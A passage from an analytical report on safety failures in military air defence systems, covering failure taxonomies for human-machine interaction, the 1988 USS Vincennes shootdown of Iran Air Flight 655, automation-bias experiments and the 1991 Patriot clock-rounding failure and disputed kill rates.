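**Safe failure** means that a system remains safe when it fails, as a circuit does when a fuse blows. A model can decline to answer and pass the case to a person, usually when the case falls close to the boundary between two labels. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that distance from the boundary means little where there were no training examples, so the model may confidently label a new type of missile as friendly. Johnson proposes "metacognition", in which an AI monitors its own uncertainty, detects unfamiliar situations, alerts the crew and returns control to them.

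The difficulty with this is time, because Varshney and Alemzadeh consider a handover suitable only when decisions are slow. For decisions in milliseconds, they recommend something like the dead man's switch that stops a train. Stopping usually makes a train safe, but shutting down a ship's defences during an attack leaves it exposed. Johnson and colleagues themselves suggest more automation when time is very short, which is when a crew would be least able to take over.

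**Procedural safeguards** include audits, training, posted warnings and continued evaluation. They depend heavily on people, and Kroll and Berzins (2022) caution in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that human supervisors of automation are often ineffective. Supervisors may misread what mode the system is in, rely on it too much, tire of its alarms or lose their skills through lack of practice.

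US Navy certification gives designers a reason to add a human supervisor. Nagy and Miller explain that a critical function needs a detailed code check, which is impractical for a learned model. Adding human involvement lowers the function's criticality rating, so the check is no longer needed. But they want evaluators to confirm that the person can observe, predict and direct the software.

### Starting from each exchange

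Johnson's lists start with the AI system and then add its operators, whereas Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) start with the moments when either passes something to the other. In the title of their paper, *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, "left shifting" means moving the analysis to an earlier stage of design.

An analyst first draws the activities of the human and the machine in parallel lanes. Each runs its own cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, often at a different speed. The analyst then marks every arrow that crosses between the lanes, such as a recommendation appearing on an operator's screen. For each crossing, the analyst adapts the relevant failures from a general list to the system, then traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

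The general list comes from two "lenses", or sets of questions. One is about human intent, meaning whether the person is using the output as the designer intended. Its four terms are use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, define use as voluntarily switching automation on or off, and misuse as relying on it too much. Disuse is neglecting it, often after false alarms. Abuse is automating a task without regard for how it affects the people who must work with the automation. Abuse in this sense is the fault of designers and managers, so it fits awkwardly in a lens that uses the designer's intent as the standard.

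The other lens concerns the machine's behaviour. The examples in the table are again hypothetical.

| Property | Question for the analyst | Air defence example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable, overall and for each class of object? | An aid identifies 98 percent of jets but 60 percent of helicopters |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern? | Most false alarms involve aircraft on one civilian route |
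| Variability | Does the same input always produce the same output? | An aid recommends different launchers for two identical raids |
| Stability | How much does a small change in the input alter the output? | A 20-metre change in altitude turns "friendly" into "hostile" |
| Uncertainty | Does the system allow for doubtful inputs and report its own doubt? | An aid gives an old visual sighting the same weight as a fresh radar track |
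| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually at the edge of the design conditions? | Identification works in light rain and collapses in heavy rain |

Under variability, Larwood and colleagues note that some systems give an input more weight each time they receive it, which could produce the double counting Ralston described.

The paper's example is an imaginary air traffic control system. When an aircraft requests an unplanned landing, an AI recommends where to fit it into the landing sequence. The recommendation may keep changing, make no sense to the controller or take too long to understand. A controller who repeatedly finds the recommendations incomprehensible may begin to ignore them, which is disuse, or follow them without understanding them, which the paper calls misuse.

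The example shows how one failure leads to another, and the same reasoning should apply to air defence. But Larwood and colleagues report no trial on a real system and no comparison of different analysts' findings. They also give little attention to enemies, mentioning adversarial attacks under stability and leaving a security lens for future work.

Stronger evidence that human-machine interaction itself matters comes from civilian AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 public incidents into 12 failure modes, all of which occurred at both low and high autonomy. They concluded that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how much it does between points of human involvement. None of the incidents involved weapons, and the records seldom described the interaction in detail.

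### Classifying from public reports

Accident investigators usually have access to the equipment and its logs, but outsiders may have only news reports. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents a scheme for outsiders, called GMF for goals, methods and failures. It records the system's goal, the methods used to build it and the technical causes of its failure.

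Annotators start with the system's goal, which is nearly always clear from a news report. They infer the likely method from the methods used in earlier incidents with the same goal, then infer the causes from similar incidents and expert knowledge. They mark each label as "known" or "potential" and attach a supporting passage from the report and, optionally, a comment.

The "known" and "potential" labels are the scheme's most useful feature, though "known" overstates the certainty. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines "known" as "almost certainly" and "potential" as "probably". In the first 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor annotated, slightly more than half of the labels were only potential, and the average incident had 3.78 technical causes.

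Inferring causes from earlier incidents can also spread errors. If annotators wrongly guess that limited training data caused one identification system to fail, later annotators will have a precedent for the same guess. The "potential" mark guards against this only if later annotators pay attention to it.

Better evidence would improve classification more than better categories would. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) want investigators to have activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used. They observe that public databases usually lack such sensitive information. Much of this information is likely to be secret for a missile battery.

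### A label that flickers

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that one database can usefully hold several taxonomies because each helps answer a different question. A hypothetical event illustrates the differences.

A warship's battle management aid uses a learned model to score each track from 0 to 1. The display shows "friendly" below 0.5 and "hostile" above it. Small errors in measured altitude give a friendly patrol aircraft successive scores of 0.48, 0.53, 0.49, 0.55 and 0.47, so its label changes four times. After a week of such changes, the crew ignores the labels. When an enemy aircraft then approaches, the aid correctly labels it hostile, but the crew does not react in time.

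| Scheme | How it classifies the event | What it helps to find | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The students' four causes | Mistrust of a recommendation, with machine-learning and human-interface causes | Both the software and the crew need attention | The flicker caused the mistrust |
| Johnson | Uncertain outputs and operators who ignore the system; causes include data errors and lack of confidence | The altitude data need checking | The display's single threshold, which fits none of the 31 causes well |
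| Larwood and colleagues | Unstable output, followed by disuse | The path from the flicker to the ignored warning | Whether a worn sensor or enemy jamming caused the altitude errors |
| Pittaras and McGregor | A known goal of identifying aircraft, with mostly potential methods and causes | How much of the explanation is guesswork | The crew's week of false alarms |

The interaction-based method best explains this event, partly because an unstable recommendation is one of its own examples. It also leads directly to the remedy Larwood and colleagues suggest, hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching a label on and off. If the label had turned hostile only above 0.6 and friendly again only below 0.4, the patrol aircraft would have stayed labelled friendly throughout.

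The remedy can delay warnings. If an attacker's score rises by 0.01 a second, waiting for it to reach 0.6 instead of 0.5 adds 10 seconds, which is twice the time available to the crew in the earlier example of a missile detected at 14 kilometres. An engineer who looked only at the flicker might miss this delay, so the design also needs testing for missed threats.

The outcome also depends on whether the crew must approve each shot or veto it. In the version above, they must approve it, and their disuse of the aid leads to a missed threat. If the system fired unless the crew vetoed the shot, it could launch an interceptor towards the patrol aircraft after a single score of 0.53. Both cases would have the same altitude errors and threshold, so a record of root causes alone would not distinguish a missed threat from a wrongful engagement.

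## USS Vincennes in 1988 and experiments on identifying aircraft

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 flying from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. The crew believed they were shooting at an F-14 fighter.

The ship carried Aegis, a combat system combining a long-range radar with computers, displays and missiles. Aegis was rule-based and used no machine learning. It recorded on tape what the radar measured and many of the buttons that operators pressed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares those tapes with the crew's memories. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. Two of his superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe, added their own assessments, and they disagree about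 which errors mattered.

### A gun battle beneath an airway

Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. After Iraq mistakenly attacked the US frigate Stark in May 1987, American commanders received clearer authority to fire first at anything showing hostile intent. Intelligence reports in the summer of 1988 warned of an Iranian attack around the 4 July holiday, and of F-14s newly based at Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force shared with airlines.

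On the morning of the accident, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser and a frigate approached the boats and opened fire at about 06:43 GMT. At 06:50 one of the cruiser's two main guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell from the consoles in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fought.

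Flight 655 had taken off at 06:47, 27 minutes late, on a route that led almost straight towards the ship. The control tower did not warn the pilots about the battle. The aircraft climbed normally and stayed inside its airway, a corridor 20 nautical miles wide, but it was about 3.4 miles from the centre line. The cruiser's captain, Will Rogers, had noticed that airliners usually kept to the middle.

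Rogers learned of a possible threat about 3 minutes 40 seconds before he decided to fire. That is nearly nine times the 25 seconds in the earlier cruise missile example, so the crew lacked attention more than time. Rogers kept his display set to show the gunboats and relied on an officer beside him for the air picture, but that officer was also handling the ship's radio reports to the regional command. Rogers had meant to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away but waited because it was emitting no radar signals. Crist put the actual decision window at under a minute.

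Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. The missiles launched 17 seconds later and hit the airliner 21 seconds after that, 8 miles from the ship.

The ship had broadcast repeated warnings, and the lack of an answer counted more heavily against the aircraft than it should have. Some warnings went out on a military distress frequency. According to a briefing for newly arrived ships, neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer on it, so silence there could not distinguish an airliner from a fighter. Others went out on the civil distress frequency, but the pilots were climbing and talking to two air traffic control centres, and Fogarty thought they were probably not listening to it. The warnings were also poorly worded. One addressed an "unknown aircraft" by its course and speed, and another addressed an "Iranian F-14", which no airline pilot would take as meant for them.

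### A reply from a different aircraft

Aegis sent an IFF query to each aircraft once a minute. Transponders can reply in several modes, including Mode II, which is military, and Mode III, which airliners and military aircraft both use. Flight 655 replied in Mode III with the code 6760, which the control tower had assigned, and the tapes contain no other reply from it. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft equipped for Mode II.

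The false reply came through separate equipment that an operator had to aim by hand. The crew's identification supervisor selected the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on the screen moved with the airliner, but the range gate, the band of distance from which the equipment accepts replies, stayed near the airport. A layer of air over the sea was carrying radio signals much farther than usual that day, so a reply from a military aircraft parked at the airport could have reached the ship. The supervisor's readout showed Mode II with the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14 to the room.

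The investigation lists one F-14 patrol a day from Bandar Abbas in the eight days before the accident, and airline departures under six flight numbers on the day itself. Leaving aside other military flights, an unknown aircraft taking off was about six times as likely to be an airliner as an F-14. A Mode II reply from the aircraft itself would easily have outweighed those odds, because the airliner had no equipment that could send one. But Ralston's method of multiplying likelihoods assumes that every reading belongs to the aircraft in question, and the Mode II reply did not come from Flight 655.

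The crew had chances to notice that the aircraft was not an F-14. The tactical information coordinator, who passed air track information to the team, queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply, but he kept reporting an F-14. One officer said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. On the Sides, a frigate 18 miles away, a crew member judged that the aircraft was carrying pilgrims to Mecca. He thought he had told the officer directing the frigate's weapons, but that officer did not remember hearing it.

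Crowe argued that the false reply was not a critical error because, without it, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe understated how widely the F-14 label spread. An operator attached it to the track on the large display, and the crew reported an F-14 to the regional commander, who approved the engagement partly on that basis. The "assumed hostile" label was also doubtful. It came from a standing order to treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy, which Crist said after the accident he would have corrected.

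### Climbing on the tapes, descending in the reports

The tapes show that the airliner climbed continuously until the missiles hit it, reaching 13,500 feet. Witnesses on the USS Sides also recalled it climbing, but several people on the Vincennes remembered it descending.

| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | Altitude a crew member recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
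| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10, at launch | 12,950 | 7,800 |

The first and last recollections come from the same operator, who was broadcasting warnings on the military frequency. In recordings of those warnings, the operator gave successive altitudes of 4,000, 7,000 and 9,000 feet, which match the tapes. The crew could evidently read the altitude correctly until about two minutes before the missiles hit. The operator's memory of a descent from 12,000 feet contradicts the recorded warnings.

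Most of the reports that reached Rogers came from the tactical information coordinator. Once the aircraft was about 15 miles away, he used every gap on a crowded voice circuit to report that it was descending and speeding up. The officer advising Rogers had the correct altitude on a console in front of him but did not check it. He later explained that he "had no reason to doubt" the people reporting.

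A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort the evidence to fit that expectation. This is plausible for a crew under fire who believed they had identified a fighter, but it is hard to test because almost any misreading in the expected direction would count as support.

Fogarty offered a simpler possibility, that the coordinator had confused range with altitude or had called out ranges that others took for altitudes. The numbers fit this well. At 06:54 the aircraft was 12 miles away at about 12,400 feet, so "twelve" was roughly correct as either miles or thousands of feet. As the aircraft approached, its range would have fallen to eleven, ten and nine miles. Anyone who took those ranges for altitudes in thousands of feet would have thought it was descending 1,000 feet per mile, the rate that Crist says the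 coordinator reported.

Another explanation involves the airliner's track number. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, while the Sides numbered it 4131, and the computers kept 4131. The number 4474 then went to a friendly military aircraft more than 100 miles away. *Machine Failing*, Ding's study of software in military accidents, describes a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway in which crew members asked about 4474 and got data on the other aircraft, which was descending to land on a carrier.

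Some of the record supports this. One operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, when the aircraft with that number was flying at 448 knots. At least two of the crew recalled the airliner's speed as 445 or 450 knots, although it was flying at about 380. But 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator selected it, probably before the coordinator began reporting a descent, so confusion with 4474 explains the false speed better than it explains his last reports. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up between tracks because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that does not exclude confusion over the reuse of 4474.

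Crowe and Crist also disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crowe thought it unlikely to have decided whether Rogers fired, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. Crist wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Rogers testified that it was one piece of information among many. Crist's view seems more likely because Rogers had already held his fire once, but the tapes cannot show what he would have done without the report.

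The crew's version also became the first public account. Crowe at first announced that the aircraft had been diving outside its corridor at more than 500 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### What Aegis did and did not identify

Later writers disagree about how the Aegis system classified the airliner. Cruz and colleagues, following the military ethicist Jai Galliott, write that the system categorised it as a fighter. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis correctly identified it as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected that identification.

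The investigation supports neither claim. Crowe pointed out that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that people made that decision. The F-14 label on the display may be the origin of the first claim, but an operator had put it there. The declassified text describes one automatic rule for marking tracks as assumed enemies. It applied to objects above 55,000 feet flying at 1,150 knots or more, about three times the airliner's speed.

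The second claim may rest on the accuracy of the radar and IFF data. Those data were consistent with an airliner, but a correct altitude and a Mode III code were not enough to identify the aircraft as one, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed airline routes.

The remedy depends on which failure occurred. Better identification software would be the remedy if Aegis had called the airliner a fighter, and making crews trust the system more would be the remedy if the crew had rejected a correct identification. Neither would have corrected the position of the range gate or the altitude spoken aloud.

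Fogarty concluded that the crew's stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role" in the incident, and that Aegis had performed excellently. He added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the system. Fogarty found no negligence, however, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that nobody would face discipline.

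Ding objects that the investigation mentions Rogers more than 70 times but never RCA, the company that developed Aegis. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer and Vietnam veteran, had argued for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, but RCA did not include one. Operators therefore had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle.

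Much in the record supports this argument. The large displays that Rogers and his advisers used could not show live altitude. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider adding live altitude to the displays and find a way to make the IFF range gate follow the selected aircraft. Crowe suggested displaying the words "ascending" or "descending". These recommendations are criticisms of the design, so they are somewhat at odds with the finding that Aegis worked as designed.

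Ding's explanation is also limited, because the correct altitude was on the consoles and other operators read it aloud correctly on the radio. The design made it easy to make a mistake and hard for others to notice it, but it did not force anyone to report a descent. A climb indicator on the shared display would probably have helped most by letting the captain's adviser check the coordinator's claim at a glance.

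The United States and Iran settled their dispute at the International Court of Justice in 1996, according to the Fandom wiki article *Iran Air Flight 655*. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims. The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, notes that the payment was *ex gratia*, or made without admitting legal liability. Both sources give an average of about $213,000 per passenger, which is the total divided by all 290 people on board. The average per Iranian victim must have been higher, because the dead came from six countries and the money was for Iranian families.

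### Testing over-trust and distrust

The crew accepted an IFF readout even though a second query gave a different result, which fits the definition of automation bias. They then made a different kind of error by believing a colleague's spoken report over correct data on a console. Researchers have tested how people weigh such advice when identifying aircraft, though under much calmer conditions.

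The largest of these experiments, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants made an initial identification, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The adviser's description suggested either higher or lower competence.

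Asking participants for an answer before giving them advice helps to separate the two errors. Participants who abandon a correct answer for bad advice have trusted the adviser too much, while those who keep a wrong answer despite good advice have trusted it too little. If they saw the advice first, an observer could not tell whether they had followed it or would have given the same answer without it.

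Horowitz and Kahn predicted that reliance on AI would rise and then fall with a person's background in it, by which they meant knowledge, familiarity and experience combined. The results matched the prediction:

- People with the least background were slightly averse to the algorithm.
- People with a little background relied on it too much.
- The over-reliance levelled off among people with the most background.

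They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected how much people relied on the advice.

Horowitz and Kahn's experiment does not show that a short course on a new battle management aid would turn mild suspicion into over-trust in an air defence unit, though it is a worrying possibility. The experiment compared people who already differed in background instead of giving participants different amounts of training, and such people may also differ in education, age or occupation. Testing the effect of a course would require assigning some operators to take it and others not to.

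Kahn and her co-authors later ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. The cadets were less prone to misplaced trust than the public. The researchers had reasons to expect either this result or the opposite. Training in military decisions might make officers more careful, but pressure to act quickly might make them rely too much on an algorithm.

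This weakens an assumption in the first study. Horowitz and Kahn justified surveying the public by saying that nothing suggested military personnel would perform the task differently. If cadets differ, results from the public may overstate the problem in a trained force.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the difference. All the cadets attended an American military academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets took the survey in May 2025, about two years after Horowitz and Kahn published the results from the public sample, and people had become much more familiar with AI in between. Only 45 percent of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those interested in the subject may have been more willing to take part. Cadets are also future officers rather than experienced radar operators.

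Experience does not reliably protect people from automation bias either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an academic article, cites a study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation. It also cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones, meaning they more often failed to act because the automation gave no alert.

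One possible reason is that long experience with good equipment gives people little practice at catching its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reports that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A crew whose aid has been right for a year may therefore be less watchful when the aid makes a mistake.

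Distrust can do just as much harm, and it may have less to do with the machine than with people's confidence in their own judgement. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), participants gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. Doubts about the AI mattered less. Participants also put in less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction, so the same people can check less and still fail to make good use of the advice.

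Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and pass uncertain cases to people. That may suit fact-checking, where errors are easy to correct. In air defence, a model that is confident about a type of aircraft missing from its training data could fire on an airliner without anyone reviewing the decision. The experiment's explanation for distrust is more relevant to air defence than its policy. If the crew in the students' scenario distrusts an aid because they have too much faith in their own plan, explaining how the aid works may achieve little.

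### From a survey to a ship under fire

The experiments apply only partly to combat. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, were not under fire and had no lives at stake. Their reward was a bonus of 0.1 percent of the points in a course. Stress could increase reliance on a machine, because checking its output takes attention, or reduce it, because people fall back on what they expect. The Vincennes crew seem to have shown both effects within four minutes.

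The experiments also test one person with one adviser. On the Vincennes, information passed through several people before it reached Rogers. Crowe noted that three others supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but may not have reached it independently. An experiment on individuals cannot measure how a mistake gains credibility as colleagues repeat it. Rank and personality mattered as well. Fogarty's medical advisers thought the coordinator had taken a leading role because he saw the officer in charge of his section as weak and inexperienced.

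The altitude error on the Vincennes is closer to bad advice from the human analyst in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment than to bad advice from the algorithm, because it came from a person. A crew using a modern aid might make the opposite mistake and accept the software's wrong label over a colleague's correct doubt. The experiments are better evidence for that future case than for what happened in 1988.

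The general finding that trust depends on the user as well as the machine does carry over. To find out whether an aid is safe, developers need to test it with the crews who will use it, working as a team, and include cases where the aid is wrong.

### Causes by function

The accident was a wrongful engagement, and its causes were mainly human-interface and operational.

| Function | What went wrong | Cause supported by the evidence |
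|---|---|---|
| Sense | The crew attached another aircraft's IFF reply to the airliner | Human-interface, with a range gate that did not follow the target |
| Communicate | The coordinator reported a descent and nobody checked it | Human-interface, with no altitude on the large displays |
| Communicate | Warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for | Operational, through poor procedures |
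| Engage | An officer pressed buttons in the wrong order before launch | Human-interface, but it did not cause the deaths |
| Kill assessment | Nothing: the system correctly reported a probable kill | None |

The last row shows why a correct kill assessment does not establish whether the target was hostile. Twenty-five minutes after firing, the crew of the Vincennes was still reporting that it had shot down an F-14.

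The students' grid would not have fully covered this case because it lists no operational cause for mistaking a friendly object for a threat. On the Vincennes, the standing order to assume that tracks from Iran were hostile was one such cause, and the division of work that left the captain's adviser with two jobs was another.

The shootdown involved neither machine learning nor an adversarial attack on the identification process. Iran did not imitate an airliner or send a false IFF reply. The possibility of deception still influenced the crew. US ships had detected Iranian military aircraft using civil IFF codes, and standing orders included a warning that a suicide attacker would probably behave normally until the last moment. Under those orders, the airliner's ordinary code and position in the airway were weak evidence that it was harmless.

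## The Patriot system in 1991 and 2003

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 97. No Patriot fired at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot's computer was wrong, whereas on the Vincennes the crew misreported an airliner's altitude that the computers held correctly. In 2003 Patriot batteries made the opposite error and shot down two friendly aircraft. The Patriot software was rule-based in both wars, and none of these failures involved machine learning.

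### A third of a second

The battery did not fire because its radar was looking in the wrong part of the sky, as GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains. (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, investigates government programmes for the US Congress.) A Patriot radar first searches a wide area. When it detects something that might be a Scud, the computer predicts the small region where a Scud would be at the next look, called the range gate, and processes only the echoes from that region. The system treats the object as a confirmed Scud if it is inside the gate and filters it out if it is not.

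The prediction requires the time in seconds, but Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, so the software multiplied the count by 0.1. In binary, the digits of 0.1 never end, just as the digits of one third never end in decimal. Patriot's computer, a 1970s design, stored only the first 24 bits. *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, a University of Toronto web page, gives the resulting error as about 0.000000095 seconds per tick of the clock, which is 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰, or roughly a millionth of the tick.

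In 100 hours the clock ticked 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 times, so the total error was

$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 2^{-20} \approx 0.3433 \text{ seconds}$

The table gives GAO's figures for the error and for how far it shifted the range gate. The last column scales up an Israeli measurement of a 20 percent shift after 8 hours. According to the Army office that maintained the software, Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent.

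| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

These distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres a second. GAO's text gives 3,750 miles an hour, or 1,676 metres a second, which would make the final shift about 575 metres. At either speed, the gate had moved five times as far as the system could tolerate.

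But rounding alone does not explain the miss. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are wrong by the same proportion, the errors almost cancel. Suppose the pulses come at 360,000 and 360,001 seconds. With the rounded value of 0.1, the computer records both about a third of a second early, but the interval between them is wrong by only a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels about 2 millimetres.

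Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* traces the problem to an incomplete software improvement. Programmers adapting Patriot to fast ballistic missiles had written a more accurate time-conversion routine, but did not insert it in all of the half-dozen or so places that needed it. A rounding error that had been harmless for years became dangerous because the computer now subtracted a rounded time from an accurate one. In Skeel's example, it would subtract 359,999.6567 from 360,001 and get 1.3433 seconds instead of 1.

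### What the Army knew

Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft, moving often and running for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf, the Army put batteries in fixed positions to guard bases and cities. US commanders had portable data recorders but did not use them because they feared a recorder might shut a battery down. Israeli commanders did use them, and their data on the 20 percent shift reached the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, on 11 February 1991.

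Officials there thought the Israeli case was unusual because they assumed other crews did not run their batteries for 8 hours at a stretch. They still wrote a correction and released it on 16 February, but they did not work out how long a battery could run before it lost Scuds altogether. The shift was 20 percent in 8 hours, or 2.5 percent an hour, so simple arithmetic would have given them the 20-hour limit.

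On 21 February the office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and told them that new software was coming, but it did not define "very long". The Dhahran battery had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived on the 25th, so it must have last been started on or before the day of the warning. A specific limit could have prompted the crew to restart in time. Restarting reset the clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds, so three restarts a day would have taken at most four and a half minutes.

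The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

*Machine Failing* attributes the accident to a disconnect between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software. That fits the mistaken assumption about running times, and Skeel also describes an ordinary programming mistake. The vague warning was a separate failure. By 21 February the project office had the data, the correction and a way to reach the crews, and it could have told them to restart every 8 hours without waiting for an aircraft.

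### How many Scuds did Patriot destroy?

The lack of recorders also left the Army with little evidence of what happened when Patriot did fire. About 80 Scuds came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia during the war, and Patriot engaged about 44 of them, 28 over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel. These estimates come from *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), by a panel that the American Physical Society appointed.

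Official claims of success shrank over time. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the US commander, once put the record at 33 out of 33, and President George Bush put it at 41 out of 42, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*. The Army's overall rate was 96 percent in March 1991, 69 percent in May 1991 and 59 percent in April 1992. The last figure combines very different results from the two countries, since the Army claimed 70 percent in Saudi Arabia and 40 percent in Israel:

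$\dfrac{28 \times 0.70 + 16 \times 0.40}{44} \approx 0.59$

The Army's two studies drew on records from the batteries and inspections of craters, and both kinds of evidence were poor. Operators could print a partial record by pressing a button but did not do so routinely. In Saudi Arabia a single engineer from an Army laboratory examined about a third of the engagements, days or weeks later, when people had often filled in the craters and removed the debris. The Army then counted a lack of ground damage as evidence of success, so it could count a miss as a kill if nobody found the crater.

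The display in the control station was misleading too. The interceptor used in 1991 exploded near its target and threw out 50-gram pellets, which were lethal to about 5 or 10 metres. When the interceptor's signal stopped at the expected moment of explosion, a symbol appeared on the operator's screen, whether or not a Scud was close enough to be damaged. The project's chief engineer told GAO that the fuse could go off at up to six times the required distance and the system would still record a kill. An interceptor that found no target also blew itself up after a set delay.

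A false kill symbol can lead a crew to forgo a second shot, though nobody has shown that this happened in 1991. The filmed engagements averaged about two interceptors per Scud, which gave some protection against an unnoticed miss.

Outside reviewers did not accept the Army's numbers. Steven Hildreth of the Congressional Research Service told a House committee in April 1992 that the Army's 1991 data would support a claim of only one warhead kill. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), testimony given the same day, found that the Patriot project manager's claim of success against 70 percent of Scuds was not supported by the two main documents cited for it.

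GAO published a fuller review that September, also titled *Operation Desert Storm* (1992). It examined the engagements in which the Army had most confidence, about 11 of the 44. About four had strong evidence of a kill, such as Patriot fragments in a disabled Scud or radar signs of debris after the explosion. The other seven had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that an interceptor came close. The share of all 44 engagements with strong evidence of a kill was therefore about 9 percent. Later readers could easily mistake this figure for the success rate, which could be higher or, if some of the strong evidence was misleading, lower.

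Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, went further and concluded that Patriot had not destroyed a single Scud warhead, relying heavily on 140 videos by television crews, according to GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992). In one engagement that Postol (1992) described to Congress, the interceptor's fireball overlapped the warhead on film. A tenth of a second later the warhead emerged from the glow, and about 11 seconds after that it exploded on the ground. He thought the interceptor had homed on a piece of fuel tank. Scuds of the type Iraq used often broke up as they re-entered the atmosphere, so an interceptor could easily home on the wrong piece.

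Critics objected that a news camera takes only about 30 frames a second. A Scud moving at 2 kilometres a second travels nearly 70 metres between frames, far more than the interceptor's lethal distance, so a video can't measure a near miss. Sullivan and colleagues agreed but showed that it can still prove a wide one. Let *J* be the distance the Scud travels between frames, and let *N* be its distance from the centre of the fireball in the first frame that shows the explosion, measured in units of *J*. The interceptor exploded at some unknown moment since the previous frame, during which the Scud moved at most *J*. For *N* of 1 or more, the true miss distance *D* therefore satisfies

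$D \geq J(N - 1)$

Postol and his colleague George Lewis called an attempt a clear miss only if *N* was at least 3. At high altitude, that means the Patriot missed by at least about 140 metres. Lower down, where air resistance has slowed the Scud and *J* is about 33 metres, the minimum is 66 metres. They did not estimate a distance when the fireball covered the Scud.

Sullivan and colleagues rejected most of the technical objections to this method. They also found that the Army's scores and the video scores completely contradicted each other. Postol and Lewis eventually scored 27 to 29 of the 44 engagements. If Patriot destroyed none of the warheads in those engagements, it could have succeeded in at most 17 of the 44, or 39 percent.

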